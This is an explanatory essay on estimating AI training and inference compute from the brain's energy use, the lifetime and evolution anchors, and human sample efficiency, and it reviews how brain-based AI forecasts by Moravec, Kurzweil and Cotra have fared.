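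In a 2021 preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that computation in the whole human cortex uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. They still found computation about 10^8 times less efficient than the ideal. A tenth of a watt could power at most 3 × 10^19 erasures a second, about 200 times fewer than the ceiling for the brain's full 20 watts. Carlsmith had expected such adjustments to make less than a tenfold difference.

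Chips also spend most of their energy on moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 2 × 10^-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 × 10^-9 for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids most of this data movement by storing each weight at the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that a GPU would need 300 kilowatts just to read the weights of a brain-sized network 100 times a second from memory three centimetres away.

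### Energy per operation in brains and chips

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared brains with chips by counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.7 spikes a second and 20 watts, the brain does between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey did fewer than 3.5 trillion, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers did as many or more. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 2.9 trillion per joule.

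By this count the brain is between 1.2 and 12 times as efficient as an H100. If each spike counts as 100 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain is between 120 and 1,200 times as efficient. The comparison therefore depends more on what a synapse computes than on how much power the brain or the chip uses. It also overstates the H100's efficiency, because the chip seldom reaches its full speed.

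*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second, or about 2 to 3 × 10^-14 joules. If one spike arrives each second, handling it takes about as much energy as a chip needs to add two 32-bit numbers.

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy used per word, which avoids having to define an operation. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. In public tests on recent NVIDIA chips, 12 language models used less energy per word, but they did so by serving many users at once. A brain holds one conversation at a time, and it also handles sight, hearing and keeping the body alive while a person talks. A model also loses much of its advantage when it writes thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer.

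### Whether efficiency matters to a builder

Natural selection seems to have sacrificed some performance to save energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger currents would transmit more information, but currents of the actual size transmit the most information per unit of energy. Neurons may also be slow because this saves energy. Cannell estimates that running a brain's hardware a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster about 10 megawatts. A skull could not shed that much heat, whereas a data centre can spread out its chips and cool them.

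Byrnes considers energy use unimportant for judging what AI will do. A machine that matched a person while using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $3 an hour, well below the minimum wage in many rich countries. Cannell largely agrees about individual machines. In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency* he says that a kilowatt per AI agent "doesn't matter much", because employing a person costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy the person uses.

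He thinks energy matters more for robots, which have to carry their own energy supply, and for very large numbers of machines. By his figures, the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough for at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. Byrnes expects a shortage of chips long before a shortage of electricity.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues instead that a machine far more intelligent than people would need more energy than civilisation can supply. The paper cites Frontier, a supercomputer that performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, a computer matching Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain would use about 12 kilowatts, which is no obstacle. The 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s needed to imitate every neuron with a seven-layer network would take 25 gigawatts, not far below Britain's average electricity demand. Energy is therefore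 a serious barrier to matching one person only if the highest brain estimates are correct and engineers find no method that uses less energy than copying neurons in that much detail.

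## The computing cost of learning, in one lifetime and across evolution

A computer with a brain's processing power, and enough electricity to use it, still needs training. A newborn can't do most of what an adult does, and an untrained neural network produces nonsense. Researchers have made two guesses from biology at how much computing this training takes. The first is the computation one brain does while a person grows up. The second is the computation done by every nervous system since nervous systems first evolved, which is 10^17 times as much.

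### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds a person spends growing up. Cotra assumes that people take about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. With the usual 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, that gives

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the anchor between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. At full speed on 8-bit numbers, one H100 chip would take about 16 years to do 10^24 operations, and 100,000 chips would take less than an hour and a half.

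Developers passed this amount several years ago. The table's figures for the last three models are estimates from Epoch AI. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
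| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Larger runs have probably taken place, because companies seldom publish these figures. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run by the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes of human brain computation.

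Engineers have used hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computing to train single models, and none of those models can do everything a person can. With the methods of the past few years, 10^24 FLOP was not enough to match a person. But the brain and Grok 4 learn different things, so this doesn't show that the brain learns 500 times as efficiently. A language model learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every subject people write about, while a person learns far fewer facts but also learns to cook, ride a bicycle and get on with colleagues.

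The models lack more than computing power. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more text than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some suspected that other companies had better training methods.

The anchor also understates the computation needed to produce exceptional ability in people, because one lifetime of learning usually produces only a competent adult. If one serious student in 10,000 becomes a Go champion, producing that champion takes 10^28 FLOP by the same arithmetic. The champion then declines within a decade or so. A Go program needs one successful training run, after which anyone can copy it.

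Cotra thought that if the lifetime anchor was a good guide at all, engineers would need about 1,000 times the computation it implied, or 10^27 FLOP. GPT-3 had already been trained on 300 billion tokens, about 100 lifetimes of reading, without coming close to transforming the economy. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as what a face looks like, which a model has to learn. And many companies could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2020, so if that were enough to train a model that could transform the world, she reasoned, one of them would probably have done it. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her overall estimate.

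### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers will search for intelligence about as efficiently as natural selection did. To calculate it, Cotra multiplies how long animals have had neurons by how much computation all their nervous systems did each second.

The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she assumes, the typical ancestor was tiny and did about as much computation as a nematode, a kind of small worm. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. Taking 10^21 as the typical population gives

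10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Human brains add little to the total. Seven billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each total 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the worms' 10^25, but the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

This is 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 10% and says she spent the least time on this hypothesis. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* instead proposes an upper bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, about a sixth as much, which is a small change given how uncertain the estimate is.

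A larger problem is that the calculation covers only nervous systems. A program that reran evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. A simple world might not add much. With 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half of what the calculation allots to neurons, the program could run every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface at about 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for a video game such as Minecraft. But that would leave only about 4,000 FLOP/s for the surroundings of each worm. If intelligence could evolve only in a world with realistic physics down to that scale, simulating the world would take far more computing power than simulating the brains.

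Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate with insects instead of worms. They assumed 10^25 neurons in the world at any time and a billion years of evolution, and calculated that rerunning this within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, though the inputs they list give 10^34 at the low end. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A year at 10^34 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure, and the high end is ten billion times greater.

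Both estimates are for a wasteful search. Much of natural selection acts on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Engineers could avoid this waste and test their simulated animals on steadily harder puzzles. Shulman and Bostrom think this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to narrow that range.

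### Evolution may have been lucky

Natural selection produced human intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP of neural activity, the figure used as the evolution anchor. Shulman and Bostrom explain why that much computation, plus whatever is needed to simulate the environment, might not be enough to produce human intelligence again.

Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it is must live on one of those planets, and will find that evolution succeeded there. They would find the same if intelligence evolved easily. We know that intelligence evolved on Earth, but we can't infer from that fact alone how hard it is to evolve. If it took extraordinary luck, a rerun of evolution with 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly fail, and a reliable method would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

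The estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't have this weakness. Even if the brain evolved through great luck, a working brain shows that its computing power is enough to run a mind. The lifetime anchor also avoids the weakness, provided the learner starts with whatever a newborn brain has.

Philosophers disagree about how much the selection effect limits what we can infer from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every observer who evolved comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our existence is no evidence of how hard that was. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000, which overwhelms almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom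 acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

Under the first rule, biology can still help us estimate how hard intelligence is to evolve, because the selection effect guarantees only what was necessary to produce us, not that other clever animals exist. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows did too, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If these abilities had required luck on the scale of one in 10^1000, they would be very unlikely to have evolved more than once, so the path from a simple nervous system to a crow is probably not that hard.

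That evidence does not cover the origin of neurons or the last step to human intelligence. Neurons already existed in the common ancestor, so their origin could have been the lucky step. No other living species has reached human intelligence, perhaps because people occupied the niche first, or perhaps because the last step is hard. It is safest to treat 10^41 FLOP as the computation used in one successful attempt, without assuming that another attempt would succeed.

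### Whether evolution was the brain's training

The two anchors are so far apart because they are based on different views of what corresponds to training an AI model. Training a brain takes far more computation than training today's largest models if evolution counts as part of the training, but less if only growing up counts.

Animals are born with many abilities. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used these examples to argue that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers tend to assume. Some inborn processes resemble training. In newborn mice, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open. They look much like the scene that flows past a mouse as it runs forward, so the visual system can train on artificial data before it receives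 any real data.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the energy that AI uses by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). At 100 watts, a human body uses about 28,000 kilowatt-hours in a billion seconds. Grok 4's training computation would take 48 million kilowatt-hours on H100 chips running at full speed, enough for about 1,700 people, and real training runs are less efficient. A model therefore takes far more energy to train than one person, unless the person's total includes a share of the energy that their ancestors used. But evolution contributed to a language model's training too, because the model learns from text written by people with evolved brains.

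The main argument against treating evolution as training is that the genome is too small to hold what training produces. Each of its roughly three billion letters is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome fits in 750 megabytes. At one byte each, the brain's synapses would fill 100,000 to a million gigabytes. Even a list of which neurons connect to which would be too long. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would need over 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and concluded that the genome must hold rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections.

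Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers AI, uses the same argument in a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Leading models take up terabytes, far more than the genome can hold, so evolution can't have given people the equivalent of a trained model's weights. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which measure the error a learner tries to reduce. The equivalent of setting the weights then happens during a person's life.

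The genome's size limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much searching it took to find that information. A few hundred lines of code can define a transformer, yet researchers needed decades of experiments to arrive at them. Similarly, a 750-megabyte genome could be the result of 10^41 FLOP of trial and error. Zador's argument shows that people learn most of the detail in their brains after conception, but it doesn't establish how hard it was to find a brain that learns so well.

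Cotra looked for evidence on a related idea, that training might need to find only as many numbers as there are bytes in the genome. Mice have genomes as long as ours, so if the idea were right, training a model to learn new skills as well as a mouse should have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020. Nobody had produced a model that could learn a complicated new game within minutes, so she thought the idea unlikely.

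Steven Byrnes, the physicist who entered the contest over the brain's energy use, prefers to compare the genome to the code of a learning program and the adult brain to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the research that produced the code, and growing up corresponds to training. In a 2021 post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he explores what follows if the brain learns by a method very different from today's neural networks, which people could understand but haven't yet discovered. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions, but they answer Cotra's point about companies that could already afford the computing, because no company can run a method that nobody knows.

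Under those assumptions, Byrnes expects engineers to need less computation than the lifetime anchor, whereas Cotra expected them to need 1,000 times more. The anchor comes from estimates of the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a program that used the brain's method directly wouldn't have to imitate them. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a circuit of neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Byrnes also thinks Cotra counted some inefficiency twice, since a figure in FLOP already measures a machine's work. He considers it plausible that training from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

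Byrnes's matching seems better than the alternative for a single training run, because a childhood and a training run each set the connections of one network. But it also means that the lifetime anchor leaves out some of the computation needed to develop AI. Engineers who don't have the brain's learning method must find one, as evolution did, and Transformer reports that the big companies spend heavily on experiments to test training methods. This search takes far less than 10^41 FLOP because researchers can think about what to try next.

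### Words and driving lessons

People still look far more sample-efficient than machines, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as many. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, an essay on AI and mathematics, gives rounder figures of 10^8 to 10^9 words for a person and 10^13 for a model, a ratio of 10,000 to 100,000.

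Driving is the other common example. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, which would take nearly seven million hours at 30 miles an hour. Tesla's software has driven about ten billion miles under owners' supervision. If the teenager's 16 years of waking life count as practice at seeing and moving, the teenager has had about 93,000 hours of experience. Waymo's cars then have about 70 times as much, and Tesla's about 3,600 times as much. Patel estimates that the gap in training data is 1,000 to 10,000 times or more. Miles on the road are only a rough measure of training data, because the software could already drive when it covered many of them, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

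Patel stresses that models still learn slowly even after this much training. An experienced programmer can learn a new language from a book. To teach a model a new professional skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel thinks most recent progress has come from more and better data of this kind, with little improvement in how much a model learns from each example.

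### How much of the gap is real

Many of these comparisons set an educated person against a network that starts with random weights. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on what they already know. They disguised everything familiar in a simple video game, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders or monsters like monsters. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the disguised version. Most of the disguises had little effect on a learning program, because it started with no knowledge of ladders or monsters.

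Trained models also learn some things quickly. A leading language model can often use unfamiliar software correctly as soon as it is given the manual. This is closer to how an educated adult learns than the model's original training is, though the model usually keeps what it has learned only for that conversation.

Counting words also leaves out everything else that children take in. The human retina sends roughly ten million bits a second to the brain, which adds up to about 2 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. By this count, a child has had more data than a language model, with some 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But people born blind miss nearly all of it and are just as intelligent, so most of the retina's data is evidently not what makes people clever. Patel also notes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million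 words.

Perhaps the brain learns from less because it is bigger. Larger networks do need less data to reach the same performance, and researchers can estimate how much less. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

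N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. For a fixed amount of training compute, the loss is lowest when the N term is 0.82 times the D term. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so the D term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. D could then be smaller by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A later correction to the constants reduces this factor to about 7.

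Patel, who rounds the factor to 10, concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions, and that people must be on a different scaling curve. This is a strong argument against the idea that engineers could close the gap just by enlarging today's models. It applies less to networks that learn in other ways, because Hoffmann's formula describes one kind of network, trained mostly on a single pass through each text.

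Programs that learn in other ways can need much less data. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns old Atari games from two hours of play. It builds its own model of how the game works, plans with it, and goes back over its past experience as it improves. Its average score is higher than the human benchmark, although it beats that benchmark on only 15 of 26 games and does very badly at some that require long exploration. It learns more from each minute of play by doing more computation for each minute. Companies with trillions of words available have had less reason to use extra computation to save data.

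Byrnes disputes the conclusion that the gap mostly disappears in a fair comparison and that familiar methods can close the rest with more computing. He accepts that 30 hours of driving lessons and millions of hours of driving data aren't comparable, because a teenager has already lived for years before the lessons. But he says no known general method could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

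One possible answer is that such a network wouldn't fit in a car's computer. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion 4-bit weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. That could explain why no company sells such a system, but not why nobody has demonstrated one in a data centre with a simulated car. Byrnes is therefore probably right that some of the gap comes from methods engineers don't yet have. It is unclear how much, since nobody has given a model a childhood's worth of experience and tested it fairly against a teenager.

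### Learning from little data and the quality of the design

Engineers have worked for decades, with the advantage of foresight, and still haven't built a machine that learns from as few examples as the brain does. This counts against a sweeping version of the argument from evolution, in which natural selection is such a poor designer that engineers should easily do better.

It is easier to reconcile with the argument that Yudkowsky's character actually makes. He allows that selection can come close to the best design when it has strongly favored one trait for a very long time. Animals have been learning for hundreds of millions of years, and one that needed a thousand encounters with a predator to learn to avoid it would be killed before it learned. If selection refined anything in the brain, the ability to learn from little data is a likely candidate.

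A design that needs little data can also need a lot of computing. Under Hoffmann's formula, a model with unlimited data could use about a tenth as many weights, and so about a tenth as much computation per token, to reach the same loss as a model whose size and data are best balanced for its training compute. The brain, by contrast, has an enormous number of synapses and only one lifetime of experience, and it may need many of those synapses to make up for the shortage of data. A machine that can read trillions of words might then do the same tasks with a smaller network, which would put M, the least computing that could do the brain's work, below F, the brain-compute estimate. This reason for expecting M to be smaller doesn't depend on neurons being slow or on any flaw in the brain's evolved design.

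Developers can use data inefficiently when they train models for common tasks. As Patel points out, a company pays for a model's training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, whereas each new accountant has to learn accounting separately. The saving is less certain for work that keeps changing. A brain keeps learning while it runs, so its 10^15 FLOP/s supports both learning an unfamiliar job in a few weeks and doing it. A machine that had to do both from equally little experience might need a network closer to the brain's size.

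## How forecasts based on the brain have fared

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when machines would match people. Some of their dates have now passed, and others are close enough to check. Such a forecast depends on R, the amount of computing engineers would need at a given date with the knowledge they have by then. Nobody can measure R in advance, so forecasters have assumed it will be close to F, the brain-compute estimate, or to an amount of training compute calculated from F.

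### Moravec and the price of a brain

Moravec became interested in the brain's computing power because his own computer was too slow. In the early 1970s he was trying to give it stereo vision, but it did only about a million operations a second. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, worth about "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) describes how Moravec came to disagree and how his forecasts changed. McCarthy could still be right about M, the least computing that any program would need, because nobody knows how good a program could be, but Moravec was interested in how much computing engineers would need in practice.

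| Date of forecast | Brain's operations per second | When he expected a computer to match that |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010 for $10 million, and by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030 for $1,000 |

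Most of the change in the forecast date, from the mid-1980s to 2030, came from assuming a smaller budget rather than from repeated postponement. Moravec calculated in 1974 that the price of a transistor was falling 100-fold every decade. At that rate, it takes a little over three decades for the price of a machine to fall from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of a few million. Raising the brain estimate 100-fold adds another decade. Counting from 1984, that leads to about 2026, so the first forecast, adjusted for the smaller budget and higher brain estimate, roughly matches the last.

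Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got more than 10 trillion operations a second, six years earlier and for less money than he predicted in 1988. The PlayStation 5, a $499 games console released in 2020, does about 10 trillion a second, a decade before he expected a $1,000 machine to. However, graphics processors like the one in the PlayStation reach such speeds only on highly parallel arithmetic, whereas Moravec was thinking of general-purpose instructions.

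### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted about intelligence

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary Moravec in 1988 says that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". The real Moravec was writing about hardware. He predicted that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" (10 trillion operations a second) before 2010.

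Paul Christiano, commenting under the dialogue, called its version of Moravec's argument uncharitable and probably a misreading. The essayist Gwern Branwen also objected. He read Moravec as treating cheap hardware as a precondition for serious research, without committing to how long the research would then take. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have improved the argument between 1988 and 1998. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still lists the supposed 2010 forecast as a prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and says Moravec later changed the date to 2040.

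In his 1988 book, Moravec also forecast what machines would be able to do. He expected that a robot working alongside people "in half a century" would reason "astonishingly better" than they do but see and move only about as well. That forecast is for 2038, so it hasn't failed. Anyone who cites Moravec as proof that brain-based forecasting doesn't work is relying mostly on a date he gave for a supercomputer.

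By the late 1990s Moravec was also linking ability to hardware more directly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998), he expected the necessary hardware "in cheap machines in the 2020s" and argued that AI improves as fast as the computers available to researchers. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), he wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence came from his own field, robotics. The computers available to researchers there stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990, then reached 100 million by the mid-1990s, and robots began to drive long distances at speed.

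Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much further off. He wrote in 2001 that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy "one Human Brain capability", which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2023, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, then the fastest graphics card for home computers, cost $1,599 and did about 8 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers. A thousand dollars bought about 400 times less computing power than he expected, or almost 50 times less if 8-bit operations are counted instead.

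Kurzweil's forecast for AI looks better. According to AI Futures Project, around 2000 he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also started from the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. Many forecasters now give similar dates. But if Kurzweil turns out to be right about AI, it will be despite his hardware forecast, because $1,000 computers did not match his estimate of the brain's computing power on time. Developers made up for the slower progress in hardware by building data centres that cost billions of dollars.

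### Cotra's model

Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with a brain that is already running. In a 2020 model, Cotra also included the computing needed for training, and estimated when a developer could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten sets out the steps of her model.

She began with a network that uses 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She assumed about ten operations a second for each weight, which gives 10^15 weights. She then used results from existing networks to estimate the training compute. This depends on what she called the horizon, which is how long a learner has to wait to find out whether it did well. The horizon is a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for starting a company. Nobody knows which horizon matters for AI that could transform the economy, so she made estimates for three. She added the lifetime and evolution anchors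 and a sixth estimate that treats the genome as what is trained.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Lifetime | 10^24, or 10^27 after her adjustment | 5% |
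| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world produces in a year. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the computing required every two to three years. If both halve every two and a half years, the cost of the run falls about 65,000-fold by 2040, to $150 billion. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that. At that rate, spending would reach about $180 billion in around 2040, enough to pay for the run. She combined all the anchors, with wide uncertainty around each, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

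The anchors constrain the forecast only loosely. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude of training compute, and expresses doubt that it should make anyone much more certain about when AI will arrive.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the 20-watt test

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Eliezer says the date AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody has a graph of how the computing requirement falls as knowledge grows. He argues that forecasters can't get one from the brain, because evolution used very different methods. Studying the retina more carefully wouldn't help, since that would measure the retina's computing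 power, not how the requirement falls.

Eliezer compares forecasts based on the brain's computation with one based on its 20 watts of power to argue that such reasoning fails in general. He thinks the forecasts based on computation seem more sensible only because we know how brains use energy but not how they use computation.

Both benchmarks have done badly, but watts have done worse than FLOP/s. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, drew about 150 kilowatts, as much as 7,500 brains. A forecast based on watts would have been wrong by at least 80 years. In 2008, Roadrunner at Los Alamos became the first computer to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A forecast based on FLOP/s would have been wrong by at least 18 years, during which neural networks went from reading handwritten digits to writing software.

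Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if power use were related to AI's abilities in the way computation is. His reply, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, lists conditions such as AI improving systematically as it uses more power, and machines showing insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. Computation meets the first condition well, since language models make smaller errors as their training compute grows. The second is harder to check because it relies on comparisons like the one between a StarCraft program and a honeybee.

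Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead, and Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 computer to match the brain was 22 years ahead. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a set of past predictions that AI Impacts had collected. The trend fit the rule well only after he removed every date after 2100, and the typical forecast was then 25 years ahead. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that any particular forecast was wrong. If AGI arrives around 2030, the people who put it thirty years away in 2000 will have been right. Forecasts that don't use the brain haven't been obviously better. As a teenager in 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 "the most realistic estimate" for AI that improves itself beyond human ability.

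### Hardware, ideas and a chess match across time

In a comment that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the estimate for rerunning evolution, defends the use of computing in forecasts. He argues that the computing used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human research has grown by only a few. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better methods. A forecaster who can follow only one input should therefore follow computing.

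Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this could be true when some old methods seem hopeless at any scale. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that matched key phrases to stock replies, would not perform like GPT-3 on a faster computer. Mark Xu replied that each method has a range in which extra computing helps, beyond which the gains shrink. Within that range, an old method may be only modestly worse than a new one, and the new method matters mainly because it can use much more computing.

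A chess comparison that Christiano commissioned illustrates this. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Software from about twenty years later would have let its team win with about a fiftieth of the computing, whereas modern hardware would have made the original program more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. By that measure, hardware improved more. But if the aim is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs gain so little from extra computing that no realistic amount would be enough.

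Cotra's model assumes that better methods steadily reduce the computing required. Eliezer objects that, at her rate, someone in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing AlphaGo used, which he considers absurd. The chess results support him. A single rate of algorithmic progress is an average that works over a limited range, and it may fail badly when one kind of method replaces another.

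Shulman's argument, which doesn't depend on synapse counts, gives a good reason to follow the growth of computing, but it doesn't show how much will be enough.

### The 2026 review of Cotra's forecast

In 2026, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with the record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) defines effective compute as physical computing multiplied by the quality of the software, so if methods improve tenfold, one FLOP counts as ten.

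Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computing would fall. They ignored the growing length of training runs, but their biggest mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI put the figure at 3.0. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected.

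The expected figure of 3.6 may make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing alone, so one of the two could be a mistake. Cotra's assumptions about prices, methods and spending imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 a newer network needed one forty-fourth as much, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra expected slower progress on a harder and less clearly defined goal, so she reduced the rate to about 1.3-fold a year. Later research found that methods instead improve faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Using the AlexNet figure unchanged would have removed about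 a third of her error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

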